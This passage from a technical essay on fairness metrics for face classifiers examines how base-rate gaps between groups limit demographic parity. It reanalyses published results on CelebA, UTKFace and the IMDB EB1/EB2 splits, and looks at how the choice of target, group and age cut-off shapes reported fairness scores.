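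| Training | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Minimum error sum by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| Adversary, weight 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Adversary, weight 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| Adversary, weight 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The last column follows from the base-rate gap of 0.197. The ordinary network already made more errors than exact parity would require, so the bound allowed it to reach parity without making more. Reducing the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.032 raised the error sum by only 0.02. The last small improvement in parity raised it much more, and the bound doesn't explain that increase.

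An accurate face classifier's parity gap can't be far below the base-rate gap. If a gender classifier is right about 97.7 percent of faces in both age groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to 4.6 points. The base-rate gap on UTKFace is 18.4 points, so the classifier's parity gap there must be at least 18.4 − 4.6 = 13.8 points. A method with a gap of 5 points on the same test images would have to mislabel many more people.

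Zhao and Gordon also prove a version of the bound for a network's internal features. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses only those features gives the positive answer equally often in both, so its error sum is at least the base-rate gap. This affects the many training methods that try to remove all information about gender from a network.

One solution is to make the features similar only among people with the same true label, as Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) do in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. If this fully succeeds, both groups have the same true and false positive rates, and the paper proves that the parity gap then can't exceed the perfect classifier's. This follows from the three-part formula, because equal error rates leave only the base-rate part and T̄ − F̄ is never larger than 1. Requiring equal error rates doesn't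 force a classifier to make errors, because a perfect classifier meets that requirement.

### Blond hair in CelebA

Published tests on CelebA often use blond hair as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, and most don't involve age. Mao and colleagues report how many of the 19,962 images in the standard test set fall into each combination of hair color (blond or not) and gender.

| Group | Blond | Not blond | Total | Base rate |
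|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 180 | 7,535 | 7,715 | 2.3% |
| Women | 2,480 | 9,767 | 12,247 | 20.2% |

A perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 17.9 percentage points, or 0.179. To reach zero without changing its answers for men, it would have to label about 2,194 of the 2,480 blond women as not blond. It would make fewer errors by keeping its answers for women and labeling about 1,382 non-blond men as blond. Overall accuracy would then still be 93 percent, because men are the smaller group.

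When the target is blond hair, a serious failure can also have little effect on the demographic parity gap. Suppose a classifier labels every face correctly except that it never recognises a blond man. Its true positive rate is 1 for women and 0 for men, so its equalized odds gap is 1, the worst possible value. Its parity gap is 0.202, only 0.023 more than the perfect classifier's, because only 180 of the 7,715 men are blond and missing all of them barely changes the share of men labelled blond.

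### Thirteen methods and a perfect classifier

With these values, we can add a perfect classifier to a published comparison. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 13 methods that researchers had previously evaluated on different datasets and with different metrics. They trained each method on four tasks, with the same type of network (ResNet-18) and the same data split. They started from the original papers' recommended settings, adjusted them for datasets those papers had not used, and repeated every experiment ten times.

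One task was to predict blond hair on CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Two others were to predict gender on UTKFace, with age or race as the sensitive attribute. The fourth used CIFAR-10S, a set of object pictures in which some classes are mostly in colour and others mostly in greyscale.

Four of the methods change the training data or its weighting. Undersampling discards images until all cells are the same size, oversampling repeats images from the smaller cells, and upweighting gives images from rare cells more influence. Bias Mimicking trains on several subsamples, each with the same mix of groups in every class. Six methods change the training itself, including FLAC, which discourages the network from grouping images by the sensitive attribute, and Mao and colleagues' FDR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data with a penalty for unfairness. The remaining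 three leave a finished model as it is and alter the images it receives. One of these, FAAP, adds a perturbation meant to hide the sensitive attribute from the model.

The table gives Yang and colleagues' average results for the three face tasks. They did not include a perfect classifier, so its row is calculated from the cell counts that Mao and colleagues published.

| Method | CelebA: parity gap | CelebA: equalized odds gap | UTKFace, age groups: parity gap | UTKFace, race groups: parity gap |
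|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.131 | 0.066 |
| FLAC | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| *Perfect classifier* | *0.179* | *0* | – | – |
| FAAP | 0.185 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.153 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| Bias Mimicking | 0.208 | 0.247 | 0.098 | 0.023 |
| MFD | 0.210 | 0.399 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| Domain-independent training | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.492 | 0.029 |
| Upweighting | 0.258 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.045 |
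| FairReprogram (patch) | 0.265 | 0.559 | 0.499 | 0.168 |
| BC+BB | 0.272 | 0.401 | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| FairReprogram (border) | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| Adversarial training | 0.330 | 0.495 | 0.596 | 0.240 |
| Oversampling | 0.338 | 0.438 | 0.458 | 0.079 |

On CelebA, the perfect classifier would come third on demographic parity, behind FDR and FLAC. The classifier that never recognises a blond man would have a smaller parity gap than nine of the 13 methods. On these images, a classifier could reach a parity gap of zero only if its error rates for men and women added up to at least 17.9 percentage points, yet Yang and colleagues describe a value of zero on any of their fairness metrics as absolute fairness.

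The comparison is valid only if Yang and colleagues used the standard test set. Their 19,962 test images and 19,867 validation images match the sizes of the standard sets. Their training set has 93,141 images, while the official one, which *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (2021) and other papers use, has 162,770. This is probably because their repository, *DL Fairness Study*, builds partly on the code for *Bias Mimicking* (2022), which used a version of CelebA that deliberately strengthens the tie between hair colour and gender.

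Removing all but 2,000 of the 71,629 non-blond women from the official training set would leave exactly 93,141 images. Neither paper mentions doing this, but if it happened, 92 percent of the women in the training set were blond, compared with 2 percent of the men. Training on these images would strongly favour using gender as a clue to hair colour. That would affect the true-positive and false-positive parts of the network's parity gap, but not the perfect classifier's score, which depends only on the test images.

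### Similar parity, different errors

FAAP and undersampling have almost the same parity gap on CelebA, 0.185 and 0.186, but their equalized odds gaps are 0.524 and 0.048. Yang and colleagues also report the difference in true positive rates, the average of the two error-rate differences, and the difference in overall error rates. With the base rates of the test set, one can use the published metrics to solve approximately for each group's true and false positive rates. Some of the published differences lack signs, but for FAAP, undersampling and FLAC, only one combination of signs keeps all four rates between 0 and 1, allowing for rounding.

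| Classifier | Parity gap | Base-rate part | True-positive part | False-positive part | Blond men recognised | Blond women recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| FLAC | 0.170 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 72% | 88% |
| FAAP | 0.185 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 11% | 63% |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.150 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 92% | 96% |

With undersampling, the network recognises nearly all blond people of both sexes, and four fifths of its parity gap is the base-rate part. With FAAP, it misses most of the blond men and over a third of the blond women. These errors reduce the base-rate part to about 0.060, but unequal treatment raises the total gap to almost the same level as undersampling's. The exact split depends on using the mean of the two groups' rates, because FAAP's error rates differ so much between men and women. Using one group's rates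 instead would put the base-rate part between about 0.02 and 0.10, still well below undersampling's.

The reconstruction agrees with the accuracy figures. Yang and colleagues noticed that FAAP's ordinary accuracy on CelebA was much higher than its balanced accuracy, which gives the blond and non-blond classes equal weight. A classifier that misses many blond people would produce this pattern, because 87 percent of the test images show people who are not blond.

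FLAC's parity gap is smaller than the perfect classifier's, but the network misses 28 percent of the blond men and 12 percent of the blond women. We can't recover FDR's signs from the published averages, but by the error bound, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.179 − 0.139 = 0.040. In Mao and colleagues' own tests on CelebA, FDR reached a weighted accuracy of 0.892 when tuned for equalized odds, compared with 0.913 for retraining the last layer without balancing or a fairness penalty. FDR has the second-smallest equalized odds gap in the comparison, so it treats men and women more equally than most of the other methods, but its parity gap of 0.139 is not evidence that it is fairer than a perfect classifier.

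Yang and colleagues conclude from their results table, and from correlations between the metrics over all the datasets, that a method that does well on one fairness metric usually does well on the others. Some of the correlation may come from differences between tasks, because a task on which most methods do badly raises several metrics at once. FAAP is a clear exception within CelebA, where it ranks third of 13 methods on demographic parity and eleventh on equalized odds. Someone choosing by demographic parity alone would have almost no reason to prefer undersampling to FAAP.

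### Why rankings shift between datasets

No method in the comparison was best on every task. For example, Yang and colleagues compare BC+BB, which trains a network to treat images with the same label alike across groups, with domain-independent training, which gives each group its own final classifier. BC+BB has a much smaller parity gap with age groups on UTKFace (0.145 compared with 0.492), but domain-independent training is ahead on the other three tasks. FDR ranks first on CelebA but eighth with race groups on UTKFace. Yang and colleagues conclude that results from one dataset are hard to generalise to others.

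Much of this variation is real. The two UTKFace tasks use the same target and similar photographs, but domain-independent training has an equalized odds gap of 0.810 with age groups and 0.016 with race groups. Differences in base rates can't explain this, because equalized odds compares people with the same true label.

Base rates matter when comparing the size of parity gaps across tasks. Undersampling has a parity gap of 0.186 on CelebA and 0.031 on UTKFace with race groups, so by that measure it is six times as unfair on CelebA. Its equalized odds gaps are much closer, at 0.048 and 0.021. About 0.150 of the CelebA parity gap comes from the difference in base rates between men and women, which no improvement in how the classifier treats them would remove.

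The corresponding values for a perfect classifier on UTKFace are unknown, because Yang and colleagues don't publish the cell counts of their test images. Mao and colleagues' UTKFace counts can't be used instead, because the test images may not have the dataset's natural proportions. Earlier work on these tasks, including *FLAC* (2023), imposed a 90 percent dependence between gender and the sensitive attribute for training, then measured accuracy on a separate unbiased test set. Yang and colleagues may have followed a similar procedure.

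For race groups, the published metrics at least limit how large a perfect classifier's parity gap could be. Domain-independent training has a parity gap of 0.029 and an equalized odds gap of 0.016, so the part of its parity gap that comes from base rates is at most their sum, 0.045. In *Bias Mimicking*, the same method classified about 91 percent of faces correctly on this task, averaged over the four cells. At that accuracy, the base-rate gap in the test images would be no more than about 0.06. A parity gap of 0.15 would then be far above a perfect classifier's gap on this task, but below a perfect classifier's gap on CelebA.

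## How do researchers choose targets, groups and age cut-offs, and does the choice decide the result?

A perfect classifier's parity gap equals the difference in base rates between the groups, so researchers partly determine a model's score before training, when they choose the target and the two groups. Many papers reuse attributes from earlier papers with little discussion. The Fair Fairness Benchmark by Han and colleagues is unusual because it checks which datasets suit fairness tests.

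### A benchmark that looks for gaps

The benchmark includes 45,079 training runs on 14 datasets. Ten are tables of personal records, such as census or credit data. The other four are UTKFace, with age as the target, and three versions of CelebA, with "attractive", "wavy hair" and "smiling" as targets. Before comparing methods for training fairer models, Han and colleagues trained an ordinary model ten times on each dataset, with different random splits. They recommended a dataset only if the model's gaps were large and fairly stable between runs. All four face datasets passed.

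On UTKFace, the ordinary model classified 83.3 percent of faces correctly. Its parity gap was 25.7 points between men and women and 23.3 points between White and non-White people. For the label "attractive" on CelebA, the gap between women and men was 52.4 points.

The dataset statistics in the benchmark do not include base-rate gaps, but its other figures are enough to estimate them. Its equalized odds figure is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, a third version besides the maximum and the average. For age and gender on UTKFace, the sum is 28.7 points and the true-positive difference is 17.2, so the false-positive difference must be 11.5. The class sizes put the mean base rate at about 0.46. If both differences run in the same direction as the parity gap, the three-part formula from earlier gives the contribution of unequal error rates as

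0.46 × 17.2 + 0.54 × 11.5 ≈ 14.1 points

The other 11.6 points come from the difference in base rates. T̄ − F̄ is about 0.635, based on the model's accuracy and F1 score (a summary of how completely and precisely it finds the positive class). The base-rate gap is therefore 11.6 / 0.635, or about 18.2 points.

The table shows the same calculation for the other face tasks. *FairSplit* reports the base-rate gaps for "attractive" and "wavy hair", and the remaining perfect-classifier figures are estimates. All values are in percentage points.

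| Target and groups | Ordinary model's parity gap | Part from base rates | Part from unequal error rates | Perfect classifier's parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace age, by gender | 26 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| UTKFace age, by race | 23 | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| CelebA "attractive", by gender | 52 | 17 | 35 | 40 |
| CelebA "wavy hair", by gender | 34 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| CelebA "smiling", by gender | 14 | 11 | 3 | 15 |

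On the "attractive" task, the model treats women and men very differently, at least relative to the labels. Among people labelled "not attractive", it classified roughly 46 percent of the women and 11 percent of the men as attractive. "Smiling" passed the same test for a different reason. Most of its parity gap comes from the women in CelebA smiling more often than the men, and a perfect smile detector would have about the same gap as the ordinary model.

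Choosing datasets by their parity gaps can also lead researchers to reject a useful one. Han and colleagues did not recommend a census task that predicts whether someone has a job, where the parity gap between men and women was only 0.6 points. Yet the two groups' false positive rates differed by almost 10 points. A difference in base rates must have offset most of the effect of that difference on the parity gap.

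The choice of group affects the measured parity gap even when the model stays the same. On CelebA, the gap for "wavy hair" was 33.9 points by gender and 10.3 by age. For "smiling", the gaps were 14.1 and 5.9. The published accuracies for each task are identical under both groupings, so the benchmark apparently evaluated the same models both times.

To compare training methods across datasets, Han and colleagues divide each method's parity gap by the ordinary model's gap. The ordinary model therefore scores 1.0, and they treat lower scores as fairer. A perfect classifier would score about 0.71 for age and gender on UTKFace, 0.76 for "attractive" and slightly over 1.0 for "smiling". A method could score 0.3 on any of these tasks only by making mistakes.

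Han and colleagues describe the recommendations as their own and advise choosing metrics to fit the application. They also warn that accuracy can mislead when the ground-truth labels are biased, and say they use several performance measures to reduce this problem. But the additional measures, such as average precision, still treat the same labels as correct, so they help little if annotators judged women's ages or looks by a different standard.

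### Set-ups in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use many combinations of target, group and metric. For example, *AIM-Fair* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts smiling, youth or gender, while *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* predicts age, baldness, smiling and hats. The table compares their set-ups with those in *FairSplit*. "Natural" means the researchers did not equalise the cells in the test set.

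| Source | Dataset and target | Groups | Main fairness metrics | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FairSplit* | CelebA: attractive | Women, men | Demographic parity, equalized odds | Natural |
| *FairSplit* | UTKFace: up to 25, 26–45, over 45 | White, Black, other | Demographic parity, equalized odds | Natural |
| *FairSplit* | FairFace: 30 or older | Women, men | Demographic parity, equalized odds | Natural |
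| *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation* | UTKFace: over 40 | Women, men | Differences and ratios for parity, error rates and precision | Natural |
| *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation* | CelebA: bald, smiling, wearing a hat | Women, men | Same as above | Natural |
| Zhao and colleagues | CelebA: smiling | Women, men; or young, not young | Equalized odds, worst-group accuracy | Natural |
| Zhao and colleagues | CelebA: young | Women, men | Equalized odds, worst-group accuracy | Natural |
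| Zhao and colleagues | UTKFace: gender | White, non-White | Equalized odds, worst-group accuracy | Balanced, 3,200 images |

Only one of these test sets is balanced, though SHaSaM also uses a balanced design. The proportions in the natural sets matter mainly for demographic parity.

Whether a parity metric is a difference or a ratio can change the result. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation* compares the two groups' shares of positive predictions, and treats a difference above 0.1 or a ratio below 0.9 as a frequent sign of bias. For baldness on CelebA, its ordinary model labelled about 8.6 percent of men and 0.03 percent of women bald. The difference of 0.086 passes, but the ratio of 0.004 fails badly. A perfect detector would also have a ratio near zero, because hardly any of the women in CelebA are bald. The paper suggests class imbalance as the likely reason for its low ratios.

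Sakata and Fukuchi, who divide UTKFace at 30, plot accuracy against the parity gap and count a smaller gap as greater fairness. Their method builds on *FairBayes*, which gives each group its own threshold. If a group makes up a share p of the data, the classifier gives the positive answer to its members only when the estimated probability exceeds

1/2 + t/(2p) for the group with more positive answers

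1/2 − t/(2p) for the other group

The method raises t from zero until the gap is small enough. With equal numbers of men and women and t = 0.1, a man would need an estimated probability of at least 60 percent to count as "30 or older", and a woman only 40 percent. On a dataset where the men are older than the women, closing the gap therefore means applying different thresholds to a man and a woman who look equally old.

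*FairSplit*'s selection rule also rewards small gaps. The paper reports the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that keep at least 95 percent of the ordinary model's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. On the "attractive" task, six of the seven earlier methods had parity gaps below the base-rate gap of 40.0 points, and the paper's own method had a gap of 18.3. By the error bound, that method's error rates for men and women must add up to at least 21.7 points. The paper acknowledges this drawback and prints the base-rate gap above each set of results, so readers can see what parity gap a perfect classifier would have.

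A different metric can avoid much of the problem. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* compares accuracy between groups and looks at the worst-performing group. A perfect classifier has no accuracy gap, but base rates can still create one when the classifier is imperfect. If a classifier recognises 80 percent of positives and 90 percent of negatives in both groups, its accuracy is 84 percent in a group with a base rate of 0.6 and 87 percent in a group with a base rate of 0.3. The 3-point gap comes entirely from the second group's larger share of negatives, which this classifier recognises more often.

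### Where to divide young from old

Researchers have divided UTKFace at ages 30, 35 and 40, and the choice changes both the class sizes and the base rates. Han and colleagues do not give their cut-off when they describe the dataset, but the class sizes narrow it down. One class is 1.15 times as large as the other, so the older class contains either 46.5 or 53.5 percent of the faces. *FairSplit* reports that 67.8 percent of people in UTKFace are over 25, and Mao and colleagues' counts show that 36.3 percent are over 35. The cut-off must therefore lie between 25 and 35, probably near 30.

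For a cut-off of 40, the results in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation* reveal the base rates because the paper publishes both differences and ratios. Two numbers that differ by 0.204 and have a ratio of 0.539 must be about 0.443 and 0.239, so the ordinary model labelled 44.3 percent of men and 23.9 percent of women "over 40". In the same way, the true positive rates come out at 0.921 and 0.851, and the false positive rates at 0.147 and 0.060. Rearranging the formula for the share of positive answers, R = pT + (1 − p)F, gives each base rate:

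p = (R − F)/(T − F)

The result is 38.2 percent for men and 22.6 percent for women.

| Age cut-off | Share in the older class | Base-rate gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Near 30 | 46.5% | 18.2 points (estimated) |
| 35 | 36.3% | 17.0 points (counted) |
| 40 | About 31% | 15.6 points (estimated) |

Moving the cut-off between 30 and 40 has only a modest effect on a perfect classifier's score, but the whole range is unfavourable because the base-rate gap between men and women is large throughout it. For ages in whole years, a group's mean age equals the sum, over all cut-offs from zero upwards, of the share of people older than the cut-off. The base-rate gaps at all cut-offs therefore add up to the difference in mean age, which Guilbeault and colleagues put at 5.12 years. The eleven cut-offs from 30 to 40 contribute about 11 × 0.17 = 1.9 years. The remaining hundred or so contribute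 3.2 years, or about 3 percentage points each. Cut-offs between 30 and 40 are popular presumably because they give two classes of reasonable size, but they are also where the shares of men and women in UTKFace above the cut-off differ most.

The measured parity gaps vary more than the base rates. The ordinary model had a gap of 25.7 points with the cut-off near 30 and 20.4 points with the cut-off at 40. Base rates contributed almost the same amount in both cases, 11.6 and 12.2 points. The gap was larger near 30 because unequal error rates contributed 14.1 points there, compared with 8.2 at 40.

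The cut-off may have little to do with this, since the models were very different. Han and colleagues shrank the images to 48 by 48 pixels, while *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation* used 224 by 224 pixels and a large pretrained network. Still, a cut-off near 30 is hard because nearly a third of the people in UTKFace are aged 26 to 35, and labelling errors of a few years, which are common, would move many of them into the other class.

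The same cut-off can also produce similar parity gaps on different datasets for different reasons. On FairFace, *FairSplit* predicted whether people were 30 or older and found a parity gap of 23.0 points between men and women, close to the 25.7 on UTKFace. By the same calculation as before, unequal error rates account for about 16 points of the FairFace gap and base rates for only about 7.

Using three classes and three groups raises the figures again. With age classes divided at 25 and 45 and race groups of White, Black and other, *FairSplit* reports a base-rate gap of 25.9 points and a parity gap of 27.9 points for the ordinary model. Each gap is the largest of nine comparisons, one for each class and pair of groups. Dividing a group can never reduce this maximum, because the merged group's rate lies between the rates of its parts. These scores are therefore hard to compare with those from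 a test with two classes and two groups, where the perfect classifier's gap by race was about 18 points.

### Choosing a target because it is tied to the group

Zhao and colleagues say they chose "smiling" and "young" as CelebA targets because these have the "highest correlation" with the protected attributes. They cite earlier papers with the same setting but give no further argument. Their description doesn't fit the gender data well, since the share of faces labelled "smiling" differs by about 15 points between women and men, compared with 25 for "young" and 40 for "attractive".

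However, researchers have a good reason to choose targets that are strongly tied to the group. They can only show that a method stops a network from using gender as a shortcut if gender helps predict the target. If the target and the group are unrelated, an ordinary network may already treat both groups alike, and every method will look equally good.

The ordinary model in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained on CelebA in its natural proportions, recognised smiles about equally well in both groups, with a difference of 4.2 points. Zhao and colleagues trained on 20,000 images, 90 percent of which followed one pattern, apparently smiling women and unsmiling men. Their ordinary model recognised 95.4 percent of smiling women but only 71.5 percent of smiling men. Their method, which fine-tunes selected parts of the network on a balanced set of computer-generated faces, reduced the difference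 from 23.8 to 6.1 points, but there would have been little difference to reduce with the natural training set.

Zhao and colleagues imposed the 90 percent pattern themselves, so the target's natural correlation mattered less than their explanation suggests. The choice of target still made a large difference. In their main comparison, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the same degree of skew, the ordinary model's equalized odds gap was 25.3 points for smiling and 52.0 for "young". Their method reduced these gaps to 6.1 and 28.2 points. A likely reason for the difference is that "young" is a vaguer label, which the ordinary model predicted correctly only 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for smiling. When the face itself provides little evidence for a label, a network can gain more accuracy by using gender.

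The stress test is informative here because Zhao and colleagues skewed the training images and not the test images, and because they used metrics that compare people with the same true label. Their UTKFace experiment goes further and uses a balanced test set, on which the equalized odds gap fell from 16.6 to 4.8 points. (They define the metric as an average, but the published values match the larger of the two differences.)

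If researchers put the same skew into the test images and measured demographic parity, the argument would no longer hold. If 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men were smiling, a perfect smile detector would have a parity gap of 80 points. Even a well-designed stress test gives little evidence of how much a method would help on ordinary photographs, where the label is less strongly tied to the group.

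### The same labels in vision-language models

Researchers have also used these targets and groups with newer types of model. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* extends its comparison from image classifiers to large vision-language models, which process both images and text. *FairSplit* includes tests on image features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Another group had already released these features, computed from CelebA images, for a project on reducing bias in CLIP.

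*FairSplit* leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small network on its features to predict high cheekbones while separating out information about gender. It then keeps that network fixed and trains a final layer to predict "young". On the largest version of CLIP tested, an ordinary classifier had a parity gap of 21.4 points between women and men for "young", and the method reduced it to 9.1. A perfect classifier would have a gap of about 25 points, so the ordinary classifier's gap was already smaller than that.

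If the base-rate gap is 25 points, the published error-rate gaps imply that T̄ − F̄ was about 0.52 for the ordinary classifier and about 0.30 after the fairness training. The second figure could be as high as about 0.43 if the small remaining error gaps partly cancelled. After the training, the classifier treated women and men more alike but was considerably worse at telling young faces from older ones. Its average precision fell only from 96.5 to 93.1 percent, but this understates the loss because over three quarters of the faces are "young", so even a random ranking would reach over 75 percent.

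CLIP's features carry a lot of information about gender. A simple linear classifier could recover it from the ordinary networks' features with at least 98 percent balanced accuracy. A vision-language model could therefore use gender as a shortcut, so it makes sense to test for this. However, reusing CelebA for the test also carries over the dataset's double standard for "young" and its base rates.

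*FairSplit* also provides the most direct evidence of how much the data determine the score. Using CLIP features, it resampled the four combinations of gender and smiling to change only the base-rate gap. It kept the target (smiling), the groups (women and men), the number of images, all training settings, and the overall shares of smiling people and of each gender the same. The last column below shows the lowest sum of the two groups' error rates that the bound allows under the method.

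| Base-rate gap | Ordinary model's parity gap | Parity gap with the method | Loss of average precision | Minimum error sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 | 8.4 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 |

The ordinary model's parity gap stayed within about one point of the base-rate gap on every mix of images, while its average precision rose only from 97.5 to 98.0 percent. Some of the increase in the parity gap may come from the model relying more on gender when the target and gender are more strongly tied in the training images. The experiment can't separate that effect from the change in base rates. The result still matters for published comparisons, because the same method, with the same settings and target, had a parity gap of 0.7 points on one mix and 20.3 on another.

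## What happens when each class is drawn only from certain ages?

The resampling experiment in *FairSplit* raised the base-rate gap on CelebA to as much as 45 points. In two well-known subsets of the IMDB face dataset, the gap is 100 points. EB1 (short for "extreme bias 1") contains only young women and older men, while EB2 contains only older women and young men. Researchers train a gender classifier on one of these subsets, then test it on other photographs to see whether it learned to recognise gender or used age as a shortcut.

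The splits work well as training sets for that purpose, but most fairness metrics are meaningless when the splits are used as test sets. Even results on separate test images depend on the mix of age and gender in those images.

### Two versions of EB1 and EB2

*Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018) introduced the splits. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt them from a larger pool of images and used a different test set.

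| | Alvi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 150,000 | 460,723 |
| Images after filtering | 60,000 | 112,340 |
| Program used as a filter | Microsoft's Azure Face API | Networks trained on Adience, a set of faces labelled for age and gender |
| "Young" | 30 or under | 29 or under |
| "Older" | 40 or over | 40 or over |
| Test set | Equal numbers of men and women in each age class | A fifth of the filtered images, restricted to people under 30 or over 39 |

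Both versions leave out people in their thirties to sharpen the contrast between the age groups. The cut-offs in the first column come from the text of the paper by Alvi and colleagues, but one of its figure captions gives 35 and 45.

The filtering was necessary because many IMDB labels are wrong. Rothe and colleagues had assumed that a picture with a single face on an actor's profile shows that actor, but it often shows a co-star, who is then labeled with the wrong age and sometimes the wrong gender. Alvi and colleagues kept an image only if Azure agreed with the gender label and estimated an age within 10 years of the recorded one, which left 40 percent of the images. Kim and colleagues kept an image only if both labels matched their networks' estimates, which left 24 percent.

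Alvi and colleagues trained a gender classifier on the images before and after filtering, each time holding out a fifth for testing. Accuracy rose from 75 to 99 percent. Much of this improvement must come from correct labels, but some may come from an easier test, since the filter also removed faces whose gender a commercial program gets wrong.

An estimator can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a face it misjudges. For example, if Azure misjudged the actress Marcia Cross's age as badly as the human annotators did, the filter would reject her correctly labelled photograph. Gender Shades also audited Microsoft's gender classifier, so the filter may have discarded more photographs of women and of people with darker skin.

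Filtering could also strengthen the tie between age and gender. If the program underestimates older women's ages, as DEX may do, the filter will remove more of them. EB2 has fewer than half as many images as EB1 in the version by Kim and colleagues. The age skew among celebrities is probably the main reason, but the image counts don't show how much the filter contributed. The remaining faces look their age and gender, at least to a program, so age is a more reliable shortcut than it would be in unfiltered photographs.

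### Two tasks with the same answers

In EB1, "woman" and "young" describe exactly the same faces, so nobody could tell a perfect gender classifier from a perfect age classifier by how they sort the images.

When "woman" is the positive answer, the base-rate gap between the two age groups is 1. A perfect gender classifier therefore has a demographic parity gap of 1 between them, the largest possible value.

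For a classifier that makes mistakes, let E₁ be its error rate on the young faces and E₂ its error rate on the older ones. Every young face belongs to a woman, so the share of positive answers among the young is 1 − E₁. Every older face belongs to a man, so each positive answer there is an error, and the share is E₂. As long as the classifier does no worse than chance,

parity gap = (1 − E₁) − E₂ = 1 − (E₁ + E₂)

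Zhao and Gordon's error bound normally sets only a minimum for the sum of the error rates. On EB1, every such classifier meets that minimum exactly, so the parity gap measures accuracy, and reducing it by 10 points adds 10 points to that sum.

If a classifier satisfies parity exactly, its error rates on the two classes add up to 100 percent. For example, if it answers "woman" for 30 percent of the faces in each age group, it is right about 30 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men. Its average accuracy over the two classes is always 50 percent, the same as for a coin flip. If one class is larger, overall accuracy can exceed 50 percent, but it can't exceed the accuracy of giving everyone the more common answer.

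Equalized odds doesn't solve the problem, because EB1 contains no older women and no young men. The true positive rate among older people is the share of older women whom the classifier recognises as women, which here is 0/0. The false positive rate among young people is the share of young men whom it classifies as women, which is also 0/0. Equalized odds compares both rates between the age groups, so neither difference can be calculated. Equal opportunity can't be calculated either, because it compares true positive rates.

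The difference in accuracy between the age groups can be calculated, but it compares young women with older men. If the classifier does worse on the older group, the cause could be their age, their gender or both.

Both teams measured accuracy on photographs that include the missing combinations, and neither measured a fairness metric inside a split. Kim and colleagues also tested each classifier on the opposite split, where a network that had learned only age would get every face wrong.

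### Unlearning age

The method that Alvi and colleagues designed for such data trains a network to predict gender while removing information about age. The shared part of the network turns an image into a list of 4,096 numbers, its features. One classifier predicts gender from these features, and another predicts the person's age class. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the features fixed, and train the age classifier to predict age from them as well as it can.
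2. Keep the age classifier fixed, and adjust the features and the gender classifier. The aim is to predict gender correctly while making the age classifier's answers approach an even spread over all age classes.

A "confusion loss" measures how far the age classifier is from an even spread. If it assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n age classes, the loss is

−(1/n)(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

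With two classes, the loss is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.20 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. An even spread always gives the lowest value. Aiming for wrong answers instead would leave the information in place, because reversing the answers of a two-class classifier that is always wrong makes them all correct.

In the test set that Alvi and colleagues used, half the people in every age class are women, so a network that predicted gender from age alone would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of the real networks.

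| Training images | Plain network | With age unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| EB1 | 70% | 86% |
| EB2 | 62% | 82% |

Both plain networks learned something about gender, but they also relied heavily on age. The network trained on EB1 often labelled older women as men and younger men as women, while the one trained on EB2 tended to do the reverse. A gender classifier trained on the ordinary filtered images reaches 99 percent accuracy, so unlearning age recovered slightly more than half of the accuracy lost with the extreme splits.

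Alvi and colleagues had much less trouble when all combinations of age and gender were available for training. A second classifier could predict a person's age class 70 percent of the time from the features of a gender classifier trained on the filtered IMDB images. After the gender classifier was trained to unlearn age, ancestral origin and head pose together, that figure fell to 12 percent, close to the 8 percent expected from guessing. Gender accuracy stayed at 99 percent.

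They also reversed the task and trained an age classifier on the filtered images, in which the women are younger than the men. The plain network underestimated women's ages and overestimated men's. Unlearning gender brought the distributions of predicted ages for men and women closer together, reducing their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from 0.049 to 0.027. Accuracy, which counted a prediction as correct if it was within one five-year class of the truth, fell by only 0.8 points, to 78.1 percent. Comparing predicted ages is similar to measuring demographic parity, and it is informative here because the men and women in the test set have the same distribution of true ages, so a perfect classifier would score zero.

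### A test set with more EB1 faces

Kim and colleagues reported much higher accuracies for plain networks, at 84.4 percent after training on EB1 and 69.8 percent after training on EB2. Most of this gap of almost 15 points comes from the test images, rather than from EB2 being a far worse training set.

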